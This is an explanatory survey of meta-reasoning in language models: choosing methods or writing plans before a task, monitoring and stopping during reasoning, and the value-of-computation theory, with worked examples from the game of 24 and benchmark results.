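# Meta-reasoning in language models: planning before a task and control during reasoning

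## What meta-reasoning is, and the two points at which it can act

Meta-reasoning is reasoning about how to reason, which means judging how a line of thought is going and deciding how it should proceed. A student does this when she reads an exam question and chooses algebra over a diagram, and again when she abandons the algebra after half a page. A language model can do something comparable at the same two points. Before a task, it can choose a method, write a plan or set a limit on effort (pre-task planning). During the task, the model or a program around it can examine the text so far and then continue, change direction, make a new plan or stop (in-task control).

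A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it uses all the preceding text to compute which token is likely to come next. Models do better on many hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, and researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Since about 2024, developers have also trained models to write long chains of thought by default. These are called reasoning models, and the text they write before the answer is called a reasoning trace.

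Reasoning traces can get very long, and the extra length does not always improve the answer. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a small reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. It wrote an average of 10,570 tokens per problem and solved half of them. With its thinking stage switched off, it wrote 4,134 tokens per problem and solved 40%, or three fewer problems. Reasoning models often repeat checks they have already made, and they sometimes abandon a correct solution after deliberating further. But on a problem that needs the extra work, a short trace can fail to reach the answer. Some process has to determine how the reasoning should go, either before the trace begins or while the model is writing it.

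### Object level and meta level

The vocabulary of meta-reasoning comes from psychology. *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) traces the word "metacognition" to the child psychologist John Flavell, who coined it in the 1970s by analogy with "metalanguage". Flavell meant knowledge about cognition, which he regarded as a branch of social understanding. In his view, children would have to grasp that people have mental states before they could judge their own. A rival tradition started from feedback loops, which don't require a theory of minds. In a feedback loop, a system compares its current state with its target state, acts on the difference, and compares again.

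Language-model researchers usually borrow the framework in *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which belongs to the feedback tradition. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the work (searching memory for a name, say), and a meta level, which holds a model of that work and directs it. Monitoring is the upward flow of information to the meta level about how the work is going. Through control, the downward flow, the meta level starts an action, lets it continue or ends it. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. A speaker learns nothing about the other end from speaking, so control needs monitoring to provide information about the work.

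Monitoring and control can therefore exist without each other. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models monitor themselves, starts from the premise that a system may receive accurate information about its errors and change nothing, or may apply one policy to right and wrong answers alike. A rule that ends every trace at 4,000 tokens would be control without monitoring. In the reverse case, a model gives low confidence to a wrong answer and submits it anyway. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as useful only once something acts on it.

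Monitoring can also be wrong. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students studied each item on a list until they were sure they would recall everything on a test, then recalled 49%. Their control worked, since they stopped studying when they felt they had mastered the list, but that feeling was wrong for about half the items. Nelson and Narens concluded that introspection is imperfect but still matters because people use it to guide their behavior.

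Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extended the framework from memory to problem solving. They define meta-reasoning as the monitoring and control of reasoning, which is the definition that fits language models best. Their example is an engineer who has to design a bridge. She judges at the outset that she can do the job, so she begins. Her first design feels only moderately right, so she looks for a better one. Later she realises that the better design exceeds the budget, and she calls a colleague to ask about other materials. According to Ackerman and Thompson, such judgments rest on cues, which can mislead. Answers that come to mind quickly feel right whether or not they are. People also lower their standards over time. After working on a problem for long enough, they will give answers in which their confidence is as low as 20%, even when "I don't know" is an option.

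Nelson and Narens already described both decision points. Before studying, their learner sets a target level of mastery, guesses which items will be hard and plans how to use the available time. During study, the learner judges how much has been learned so far, then continues, switches strategy or moves to the next item. People do spend longer on items they expected to be hard, so the advance judgment affects how they study. Language models also let an engineer build either stage separately, switch it off and measure the difference.

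### The distinction in symbols

Write x for the question, and a for an action at the meta level, such as "work backwards from the answer", "spend at most 2,000 tokens" or "stop here". A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each available action a probability. A pre-task method has a policy of the form

π(a | x)

where the bar means "given": the choice depends on the question and on nothing else. An in-task method chooses repeatedly as the trace grows, and at step t its policy is

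π(a | s_t)

where the state s_t consists of the question plus everything that the model has written, and everything that has intervened in the writing, before step t. Wen and colleagues draw the contrast in these terms. Their object level is a reasoning model whose weights stay fixed, and their meta level is a smaller model, the controller, which reads the trace at paragraph breaks and tells the reasoner to continue, be brief, skip ahead or conclude. Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Mindset*, use the same form of policy with a different set of actions. At each step a supervising model chooses among spatial, convergent, divergent and algorithmic modes of thinking, or ends the process.

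The state can also be numerical. In *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) compute four numbers from the model's internal activity after each sentence, including one for its uncertainty about the next words. A very small controller uses these numbers to determine which earlier steps remain available to the model and when to stop reasoning. They call this a closed loop, a control engineering term for a system in which results feed back into decisions. A pre-task policy is open-loop because it gets no such feedback during the task.

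A pre-task choice is made at the earliest possible moment, before the model has written anything, when s_t is just x. Any pre-task policy can also be rewritten as an in-task policy that doesn't use the trace. In theory, then, the best in-task policy should never do worse than the best pre-task policy, provided that it has the same actions available and that reading the trace takes no computation. In practice, each check uses computation, and a false alarm can end a sound line of reasoning.

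There are decent arguments for acting before reasoning starts and for acting during it. Wen and colleagues argue that the question alone is not enough to tell how much thinking it will need, because the same problem may be trivial for a strong model and long work for a weak one, and the need for further thought drops sharply once the model finds a promising path. In *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, Oh and Gobet (2025) propose adding a monitoring stage before any solving starts. They cite a finding by Luo and colleagues that models which begin with a poor approach seldom recover, which reduces performance by nearly 20%. Oh and Gobet tested nothing themselves, so their proposal depends on that earlier result. The two arguments are compatible, which makes the choice awkward, because the trace contains information that the question lacks, but by the time the trace exists it is already influencing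 every token that follows.

Many systems therefore act at both points. *Meta-R1* (2025) plans first, then checks the reasoning trace for signs of error, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as markers of a change in strategy. The system in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how demanding a task is before starting, then compares the remaining demand with that estimate after each round of reasoning.

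The boundary between the levels is harder to draw inside a single reasoning model with no controller attached. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) lists planning and backtracking among the strategies that such models use in their reasoning traces. The same weights produce both the working and the comments on it, in one stream of text. Nelson and Narens held that the object level has no model of the meta level, but that is doubtful here, because every later step of the working also depends on the comments. The distinction can still describe what a given sentence does. For example, "4 + 8 = 12" belongs to the object level and "This leads nowhere, go back" to the meta level.

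### A worked example: making 24

The game of 24 is a small example of the difference. The player receives four numbers, such as 4, 7, 8 and 8, and must make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once.

A plan fixed in advance might be to take one number as a factor and build the other factor from the remaining three. With 4 as the factor, the rest must make 6, which gives 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8) = 24. The plan also works with 8 as the factor, since 8 × (4 + 7 − 8) = 24. Choosing this plan requires no trial calculations, and it is likely to work because 24 has many divisors.

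This plan can fail. For example, 1, 7, 8 and 8 make 24 by addition, 1 + 7 + 8 + 8, but there is no solution that uses one of the numbers as a factor. A model that follows the plan will try every factor without success, because a policy of the form π(a | x) makes only one decision and can't abandon the plan later.

Now suppose that a model given the original four numbers starts without a plan and writes 4 + 8 = 12. A prompt from *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) has the model list the remaining numbers after every step, and in its notation the state is now "remaining: 7 8 12". The natural next step is to try 12 × 2, but 7 and 8 cannot make 2. Their sum is 15, their difference 1 and their product 56, and the two quotients are fractions close to 1. None of these gives 24 with 12 by any operation, and combining 12 with the 7 or the 8 first does not help either.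 A monitor should report that the branch cannot reach 24, and control should abandon it. The four original numbers already determined this result, but finding it required doing the arithmetic, and in that sense a trace carries information beyond the question.

A different false start shows why the quality of the monitor matters. The line 4 × 8 − 8 = 24 reaches the target but leaves the 7 unused, so a monitor that checks only for 24 would stop there and accept a wrong answer.

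Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold (a program structure around a model that organises its work), builds monitoring of this kind into a search. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model proposes several next steps and rates each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program drops the bad ones and expands the best. The search therefore depends on how accurate the ratings are. In one example from a rating prompt in *interwhen* (2026), 5, 7 and 8 are treated as promising because the numbers lie in a reasonable range, but no combination of them makes 24. The prompt gives the same vague rating to 5, 6 and 6, even though 5 × 6 − 6 = 24. The size of the numbers is a cue in Ackerman and Thompson's sense, because it is quick to judge but only loosely related to whether a solution exists. A monitor that relies on it will keep some branches that cannot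 lead to a solution.

### Competing uses of the words

Language model researchers do not agree on what "metacognition" means. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no clear definition. Many papers apply the word to any model that reviews and revises its output, which is a looser use than any in psychology. Others use it for an assessment of whether the model knows a given fact, or for a judgment of competence drawn from the model's internal representations. Fleig-Goldstein sets a much stricter test, called "meta-reflection". When the constraints of a task change, the model must maintain its performance by changing strategy, in a case where it would otherwise fail, and there must be observable signs that it adapted.

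Psychologists also disagree about what counts as metacognition. Proust reports that some consider uncertainty metacognitive only when a thinker explicitly represents it as their own uncertainty. On that view, neither a thermostat nor a program that stops a reasoning trace when a number crosses a threshold has metacognitive uncertainty. Ackerman and Thompson, however, consider the thermostat a fair model of how monitoring works.

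Zeng and colleagues use "meta-reasoning" in a second sense, for a test in which a model receives a finished solution, decides whether it is correct, identifies the faulty step and explains the error. The test covers monitoring of someone else's reasoning, but not control. This skill is useful for any system that watches a trace, but a model that scores highly might still miss the same mistake halfway through its own work, or notice it and do nothing. Oh and Gobet also distinguish meta-reasoning, which manages time and effort within a task, from meta-learning, which improves how a system learns across tasks.

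Here, meta-reasoning means judging a reasoning process and deciding how it should proceed. Either the same model or a separate controller can do this. The term does not imply consciousness or self-knowledge. Even a simple rule counts if it directs the reasoning, though how well it judges has to be measured. "Control" means steering that reasoning. AI safety researchers also use the word for containing an AI system that might act against its operators, which is a separate subject.

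## When more thinking is worth its cost

A planner or controller needs a standard for judging whether further thought is worthwhile. Rational metareasoning provides one by treating each step of thinking as an action and weighing the time, energy or tokens it uses against how much it improves the final decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good proposed it independently. Good wanted to use it to guide search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built it into working game programs in the late 1980s.

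### The value of computation

Russell and Wefald's central quantity is the value of computation, or VOC. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as

VOC(c, b) = E[ max_a′ E[U(a′) | b′] − max_a E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

Here b is what the thinker believes now, c is a computation it could perform, and b′ is what it will believe afterwards. U(a) is the utility of an action a, or how good its result is. For a language model, the action is giving a particular answer. E is an expected value, an average weighted by probability. The outer average is there because the thinker doesn't know in advance what the computation will show.

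Suppose a model is 60% confident in answer A and 40% confident in answer B, and a correct answer is worth 1. Answering A now has an expected value of 0.6. One possible check would leave the model's confidence in A at either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances. At 0.9 the model would answer A, and at 0.3 it would switch to B, which would then have a 0.7 chance of being right. The check raises the expected value to 0.8, so it is worth running if the computation it uses is worth less than 0.2. A weaker check might move the confidence in A to 0.65 or 0.55. The model would answer A either way, so this check isn't worth any computation.

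A computation is therefore worth doing only if it could change the decision. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), used that condition to rule out whole branches of a game tree. His Othello program repeatedly runs the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation has a positive expected net value, and then plays the move that looks best. It won six of eight games against a program that used a standard search to depth six, and it examined about 76,000 positions while the other program examined 4.6 million.

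Wen and colleagues use the same stopping rule to define two common faults of reasoning models. A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after the expected benefit no longer justifies the extra computation, and it underthinks when it stops while more reasoning would still be worthwhile.

### One choice per problem, or a choice at every step

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, applied the theory to people who know several ways of doing a task and must pick one. They give each strategy s a value on each problem x:

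VOC(s, x) = E[U | s, x] − γ · E[T | s, x]

U is how good the result is, and T is the time the strategy takes. γ is the value of what the thinker could have gained by spending a unit of time elsewhere. The thinker has to choose a strategy based on features of the problem that are visible before starting.

Computer scientists call this kind of strategy selection a contextual bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler picks one machine and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. "Contextual" means that the gambler sees some clues before each choice. In strategy selection, the strategies are the machines and the features of the problem are the clues. Each problem involves one choice followed by feedback, and the choice doesn't affect which problem comes next.

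Learning from that feedback is the difficult part. Oh and Gobet describe a thinker that has succeeded consistently with one strategy over fifty attempts and failed twice with another. If it always picks the strategy with the better record, it will never find out whether the two failures were bad luck. The model in Lieder and Griffiths avoids this by drawing a random value for each strategy from the range that is plausible given its record, then using the strategy with the highest value. A strategy with a short record has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest value and is tried again.

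Lieder and Griffiths tested the model on 100 people, who learned two methods for sorting lists of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick on short or nearly sorted lists, while merge sort is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. After 11 practice lists, participants chose a method for each of 18 new ones. On the six lists better suited to merge sort, they chose it 82% of the time. Three older models of strategy learning, which make little or no use of each problem's features, predicted that people would not adapt their choice to the list. The two methods had opposite strengths that were easy to see, but the features of a mathematics question may be much less informative.

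Deciding at each step whether to keep thinking is a different kind of problem. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) give the example of an emergency manager who must choose which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and who can run slow, noisy simulations of the damage to each city. Every simulation changes her beliefs, and therefore which simulation is worth running next. They formalize this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. The states are beliefs, and the actions are the available computations plus "stop". Each computation carries a fixed penalty, and stopping gives a reward equal to the expected utility of the best decision available at that point. The value of a computation must therefore include the value of the later computations it makes worthwhile.

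An example from Hay and colleagues shows what goes wrong when an agent ignores the value of later computations. The agent must choose between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. It can simulate the second option as often as it likes, paying a small fee each time. Suppose the first simulation fails, which lowers the second option's estimated success rate to 4/9. One more simulation can't change the choice, because a success would only bring the estimate back to 1/2, a tie. An agent that looks only one step ahead will therefore stop. But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 5/9, so the best policy is to continue if the fee is low enough.

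Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule continues, the best policy does too, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. Russell and Wefald (1989) had already called the rule's assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, although their Othello program relied on it and beat a standard search. According to Callaway and colleagues, the rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Long derivations often break that condition, because half a proof may not support any answer.

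Pre-task planning, with its policy π(a | x), is a contextual bandit if the model makes one choice and then follows it. In-task control, with π(a | s_t), is a sequential problem, and methods for the first don't transfer easily to the second. Hay and colleagues point out that standard bandit algorithms have no notion of stopping, because their designers assumed an endless series of trials. Learning is also harder in the sequential case, because the learning algorithm has to determine which of, say, twenty decisions in a trace led to the right answer.

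### Why the value can only be estimated

No thinker can know the value of a step before taking it, because the value depends on what the step will reveal. Calculating it exactly would also require considering every series of steps that might follow, which Callaway and colleagues describe as intractable. Even a rough calculation uses resources, and Horvitz and Breese (1990) noted in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that whatever a system commits to metareasoning is no longer available for carrying out a solution. Lieder and Griffiths add that a complete cost-benefit analysis would usually take people longer than using their most accurate strategy. The analysis could also lead to an infinite regress, because the thinker would have to decide how long to spend on it, and then how long to spend on that decision.

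The usual solution is to learn a quick prediction from experience. After each problem, the thinker can observe the result and the time taken, and learn to predict both from features of the problem. For sequential choices, Callaway and colleagues use two limits that are easier to compute than the VOC itself. The benefit of further thought should be at least that of deciding after one more computation, and at most that of knowing everything relevant. Their method estimates the benefit as a weighted mix of the two limits, subtracts a penalty for computation, and finds the weights by trial and error. They tested it on a yes-or-no prediction task in which the agent could gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, with a penalty for each. It came within 5.2% of the best possible policy at every penalty size, and on average it did 20% better than the one-step rule. The task was simple enough to calculate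 the best policy exactly, which isn't realistic for a chain of thought.

The lower limit also relies on the assumption that more computation never makes the decision worse. This is reasonable in classical theory because an ideal agent can ignore a useless result. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) finds that the assumption fails for language-model agents. It is also doubtful for reasoning models, since they sometimes abandon correct solutions. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that the returns to additional tokens shrink as the budget grows, and that the best length of reasoning varies with the problem's difficulty.

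*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of overthinking by forcing models to stop at each sentence boundary in turn and picking the best stopping point in hindsight. Stopping there raised average accuracy by 8% and used 72% fewer thinking tokens. Real controllers don't have that hindsight, and the paper's practical stopping rule cuts tokens by up to 30%. The difference gives a rough idea of how much a controller loses by having to estimate the best stopping point.

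A signal used to estimate the value of more thinking can also mean different things in different states. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, high uncertainty about the next token predicts a high value of computation in one type of state and a low value in another. The mix of the two types varies with the task and the model, so a rule that works in one setting can lead to the wrong decision in another. Low confidence is also ambiguous, because the model may need more time or may have no chance of solving the problem. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) therefore uses two thresholds, one for stopping when the model is confident and another for giving up on problems it is unlikely to solve. The method sets them on a validation set to keep the error rate within a limit the user chooses, so the user doesn't have to decide how to weigh tokens against errors.

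### A worked example: easy and hard problems

An example with invented numbers shows how accurate such a signal has to be. Half the problems are easy and half are hard. Short reasoning takes 1,000 tokens and solves 90% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones. Long reasoning takes 8,000 tokens and solves 90% of the easy problems and 70% of the hard ones. A correct answer adds 1 to the score, and every 1,000 tokens used subtracts 0.05.

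| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| Hard problem | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the model has to treat every problem alike, it should always reason briefly, for an average value of 0.50. If it could tell easy problems from hard ones without using any tokens, it would reason briefly on the easy ones and at length on the hard ones, for an average of 0.575. Perfect knowledge of difficulty is therefore worth 0.075, the same amount that using 1,500 tokens subtracts. A difficulty check that uses more tokens than that would leave the model worse off than always reasoning briefly. Hay and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, that under the best policy the average value lost to computation never exceeds the value of perfect information.

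The model can now run a check that uses 200 tokens, a penalty of 0.01, and correctly identifies both easy and hard problems with probability a. The model uses long reasoning whenever the check classifies a problem as hard.

Easy problems: 0.85a + 0.50(1 − a) = 0.50 + 0.35a

Hard problems: 0.30a + 0.15(1 − a) = 0.15 + 0.15a

Average, minus the cost of the check: 0.325 + 0.25a − 0.01 = 0.315 + 0.25a

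This is more than 0.50 only if a exceeds 0.74. A check that is right 70% of the time yields 0.49, so the model would do better without it. The threshold is high because mistaking an easy problem for a hard one loses 0.35, while mistaking a hard problem for an easy one loses only 0.15.

The check in this example could use the question alone, which would make it pre-task planning. Or the model could write 1,000 tokens on every problem, and the check could use those to decide whether to answer or write another 7,000. That is in-task control, but the totals are still 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, so the formula is the same. The timing of the check makes no difference in itself here. If the two checks cost the same, the more accurate one is better. If one costs 0.01 more, it needs to be four percentage points more accurate to make up for it.

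The result changes if the model has to start afresh to continue, discarding its first 1,000 tokens and then writing 8,000 new ones. This lowers the value by 0.05 on every problem that gets long reasoning. Half the problems are hard, and the check is equally accurate on hard and easy ones, so it sends half of all problems to long reasoning whatever the value of a. The average loss is therefore 0.025. The in-task value falls to 0.29 + 0.25a, and the threshold rises to 0.84. A check that reads the trace would have to be ten percentage points more accurate than one that reads the question to do equally well. An agent that replans midway similarly loses value for any work it discards.

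Models usually seem able to build on what they have written. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), continuing a model's own partial trace beat restarting in all nine comparisons with a matched budget, by a median of 0.31 in success rate. Fresh attempts with more tokens often caught up, and those with the largest budgets reached the target success rate in 11 of 13 cases. So a partial trace mostly saves tokens, as in the first version of the example. Traces that begin with a poor approach may be an exception, since models seldom recover from those.

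*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps in choosing a realistic value of a. It describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which predicts whether the model will solve a mathematics problem. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe was right 76% of the time. In the example, that accuracy would give 0.505, barely ahead of always reasoning briefly, or 0.48 if continuing means starting afresh. The comparison is loose, because the probe predicts success rather than whether more thinking would help. Among problems of similar difficulty, the probe's accuracy hardly changed as the trace grew, so waiting to read more of the trace would improve this signal very little.

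### Better plans and visible errors

The example favors long reasoning because it assumes that extra tokens never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If long reasoning solved only 80% of the easy problems, the first threshold would rise from 0.74 to 0.78.

It also allows a pre-task choice to affect only the length of the reasoning, but a plan can improve the reasoning itself. Suppose that writing a plan costs 0.01 and raises the success of short reasoning on hard problems from 20% to 40%. Short reasoning with the plan is then worth 0.65 − 0.06 = 0.59 on average. This is more than the 0.565 from a perfect check of difficulty, and it would still be more with any success rate on hard problems above 35%. A bad plan can do as much harm. If it lowered success by ten points on both kinds of problem, the value would fall to 0.39. A one-step estimate would miss these effects, because writing a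 plan rarely changes the answer the model would give at that moment, and all of the plan's value comes from later steps.

The trace can contain errors that can't be predicted from the question. Two attempts at the same hard problem may end differently, and only the attempts show which one went wrong. Suppose a monitor reads the first 1,000 tokens and can detect whether the answer they lead to is correct. It stops the 55% of attempts that are correct and lets the other 45% continue. If continuing never loses a correct answer, the model solves 80% of all problems at an average cost of about 0.22, including 0.01 for the monitor. The value is 0.58, again higher than a perfect check of difficulty could reach, mainly because the monitor doesn't spend 7,000 more tokens on hard problems that the model has already solved.

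If a monitor can also locate the error, the model may not need those 7,000 tokens. In the game of 24, a monitor that detects the unused 7 in 4 × 8 − 8 = 24 can send the model back one line, using perhaps a few dozen tokens. The example doesn't include this option, since its model can only stop or continue to the full 8,000.

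## Choosing or writing a plan before the task

At minimum, a model can choose a known method before it starts a task. It can also write a plan for the problem, or follow one that a person or a search program prepared earlier. The value of each approach depends on how much of the work can be predicted from the question.

### Choosing a method from a list

By 2024 researchers had published many ways of prompting a model to reason, most of which worked well on some problems and badly on others. *Meta Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta-Reasoning Prompting (MRP), which lets the model choose which method to use. MRP starts from a list of seven methods, each with a short description based on the abstract of the paper that introduced it. The list includes chain of thought, Tree of Thoughts, Self-Refine (the model criticizes and revises its own draft)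 and Solo Performance Prompting (the model plays several characters who work on the problem together).

The model receives the question, the descriptions, and a standard instruction to consider how hard the problem is and how it might choose wrongly. It then rates each method from 1 to 7 for that question:

s_i = M(p_i, p_MR, x)

Here M is the model, p_i is the description of method i, p_MR is the standard instruction, x is the question and s_i is the rating. The model solves the question with the highest-rated method.

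In one of the paper's examples, the model rated methods for playing the game of 24 with the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 7, which has the solution (7 + 4 + 1) × 2. It gave Tree of Thoughts a 6 because that method tries several combinations and can backtrack, and chain of thought a 3 because it follows a single line of reasoning. The ratings were sensible, since Tree of Thoughts solved 41% of such puzzles in the paper's tests and chain of thought solved 5%. MRP solved 31%, which suggests that it didn't always choose so well.

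Gao and colleagues ran MRP on seven tests with a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. It was not the best method on any of them, but it came second on four, and its average was higher than any single method's. The paper reports averages of 0.772 for MRP and 0.725 for Tree of Thoughts, but the individual scores in the same table average 0.731 and 0.695. By those scores, picking the best method for each test in hindsight would have averaged 0.776, so MRP got a little under half of the possible improvement over always using Tree of Thoughts. There was almost nothing to gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, because every method solved more than 91% of them.

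The weaker GPT-3.5 chose methods less well. It averaged 0.49 with MRP, but would have averaged 0.52 using Solo Performance Prompting on every question. Gao and colleagues found that faulty ratings were one cause. Choosing a method for each question can therefore be worse than following a fixed rule if the choices are inaccurate, and the same is true of checking difficulty.

MRP also gets no feedback on whether its choices worked. In contextual bandit terms, it uses the context but not the rewards. *SMART* (Liu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2024) trained models using the rewards. The model reads a math word problem and picks one of three methods: chain of thought, least-to-most (splitting the problem into smaller questions) or program of thought (writing a short program). If the answer is wrong, the model tries another method with the failed attempt included in its input. When a later method succeeds,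 the training data pairs it with the original problem, as if the model had chosen it first. The model trains on these successes and the cycle repeats. At test time, it chooses one method and gets one attempt.

In one problem, Brian has 20 video games and loses 5. His friend has 5 fewer than three times the number Brian has left. The model first wrote a program that subtracted the lost games after tripling instead of before. It then switched to chain of thought and got the right answer, 40. By the fifth round of training it chose chain of thought for this problem immediately.

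On GSM8K, SMART raised the accuracy of Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, from 40.4% with its best fixed method to 55.6%. Mistral 7B rose from 56.9% to 67.9%, and Qwen2 7B from 81.9% to 85.4%. Some of the gain came from practice, because a model that trains on its own correct solutions also gets better at carrying out each method. Gemma still reached 49.7% in the fifth round when it used chain of thought for every problem, which leaves about 6 points for the choice of method. Even this may be an overestimate. Gemma increasingly preferred programs during training, so always writing a program would have been a harder comparison to beat. On two other sets of word problems, the gains were under 3 points, and Mistral lost 0.8 points on one of them.

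SMART and MRP both choose once per question, whereas Chain of Mindset chooses again at every step.

### Writing a structure for the task

A list of methods limits the model to those that someone has already described. *SELF-DISCOVER* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) had models combine general advice about problem solving into a plan for a particular type of task. The first three of its four stages run once per task type, and the last runs for every problem.

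| Stage | What the model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 39 general pieces of advice and a few sample problems without answers | The pieces that suit this task |
| ADAPT | The selected pieces and the sample problems | The same advice, reworded for the task |
| IMPLEMENT | The reworded advice, the sample problems and a human-written plan for a different task | A plan with a labeled blank for each step |
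| Solving | The plan and one problem | The completed plan, ending in an answer |

For arithmetic, ADAPT might turn "break the problem into sub-problems" into an instruction to calculate each operation in order. IMPLEMENT writes the plan in JSON, a data format made of named fields. The model then solves a problem by filling in the fields from top to bottom.

One task gives the drawing commands for a shape and asks for the shape's name. With plain chain of thought, the model concluded early that the lines did not form a regular closed figure and answered "kite". The Self-Discover plan had a field for the start and end coordinates of every line. After filling it in, the model concluded that the path ended where it began and correctly answered "heptagon". The plan worked here by making the model write down the relevant facts before drawing a conclusion.

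Zhou and colleagues tested the method with a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on three benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains 23 varied tasks that were difficult for earlier models. In Thinking for Doing (T4D), the model must work out what the characters in a story believe and then decide what to do. MATH consists of competition math problems. One of the methods they compared it with was Plan-and-Solve, an earlier prompt that has the model write a free-form plan for each problem and then follow it.

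| GPT-4 accuracy | BBH | T4D | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58% | 51% | 70.5% |
| Chain of thought | 75% | 52% | 71% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 73% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-Discover | 81% | 85% | 73% |

The gain is very large on T4D and small on MATH. The BBH average also combines large gains on some tasks with large losses on others. Accuracy rose from 61% with chain of thought to 90% on judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and from 60% to 80% on spotting formal fallacies. It fell from 92% to 70% on multi-step arithmetic, and from 80% to 68% on tracking objects as people swap them. The method seems to help most when a problem requires the model to consider several kinds of knowledge, and it can reduce accuracy when the main difficulty is keeping track of a long calculation.

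Reusing the plan keeps the number of model calls low. Self-Discover makes three calls per task type and then one per problem. Self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer, made ten calls per problem. Another method, which generates an answer with each piece of advice and takes a vote, made 40. Self-Discover was more accurate than both on the two BBH tasks where Zhou and colleagues compared them. But its calls are longer than those of plain chain of thought, so the number of calls understates how much computation it uses. The model also couldn't reuse plans on MATH, where the problems differ so much that it wrote a new plan for each one.

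Zhou and colleagues examined 200 MATH problems that Google's PaLM 2-L had attempted with Self-Discover. The model got 99 wrong. In 74 of these, it made an error in execution, such as treating 6 as a prime number. The plan was at fault in the other 25. In one, the task was to count the numbers from 1 to 2005 that are multiples of 3 or 4 but not of 12. The plan added the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 4 and subtracted the multiples of 12 once, when it should have subtracted them twice because each one appears in both counts. Following this plan perfectly gives 1,002 instead of the correct answer, 835.

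By the same figures, PaLM 2-L solved 101 of the 175 problems (58%) for which it had a correct plan, and none of the 25 for which it had a wrong one. Most failures were in execution because most plans were correct, but a wrong plan was much more damaging when it did occur, at least for this model.

A good plan can help a model that couldn't have written it. Llama 2 70B wrote poor plans, but with a plan from GPT-4 it solved 52% of problems about ambiguous pronouns, compared with 42% using chain of thought.

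In *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025) later questioned Self-Discover's rigid format and its use of a single plan for a whole task type. They had Llama 3.1 405B write a separate plan for each problem, either in JSON or in ordinary prose. On MATH, its accuracy was 63.5% with JSON plans and 75.5% with prose plans. Mistral Large scored 67.5% with JSON plans and 76.5% with prose plans.

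Whether one plan for the whole task worked better than a separate plan for each problem depended on how similar the problems were. On a rebuilt version of T4D, where the stories all follow one pattern, Llama scored 100% with a shared plan and 78.9% with a separate prose plan for each story. Some of that difference probably came from the ten sample problems the model saw before writing the shared plan. When Gunasekara and Ratnayake gave it five samples before each separate plan, accuracy rose to 86.4%. On the more varied BBH, separate prose plans were slightly better than shared ones for Llama, and 3.5 points better for Mistral.

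### Two meanings of "meta-prompting"

The term "meta-prompting" refers to two different techniques. In *Meta Prompting for AI Systems* (Zhang, Yuan and Yao, 2023), a meta-prompt is a reusable template that describes the form of a solution without worked examples. The paper's template for quadratic equations has the model identify the coefficients, compute the discriminant (b² − 4ac), use its sign to decide which formula applies, and state the roots. A few-shot prompt would show the model several solved equations instead.

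With a template of this kind, the base version of Qwen-72B, which had no additional training to follow instructions, solved 46.3% of MATH problems and 83.5% of GSM8K problems. With chain-of-thought prompting, the same model solved 35.2% and 78.9%. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the figures come from different reports, whose prompts and scoring can differ, and a different wording of the template might change the result.

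Zhang and colleagues describe their templates with category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. The mapping from tasks to prompts must preserve composition, so the prompt for a two-step task must be the prompt for the first step followed by the prompt for the second. They point out that this guarantees only that the prompts fit together, and that the model may still fail to follow them or answer incorrectly. In a recursive version, one model proposes changes to a template, a validator checks that the changes have the right form, and another model uses the result. None of these steps measures whether the new template improves accuracy.

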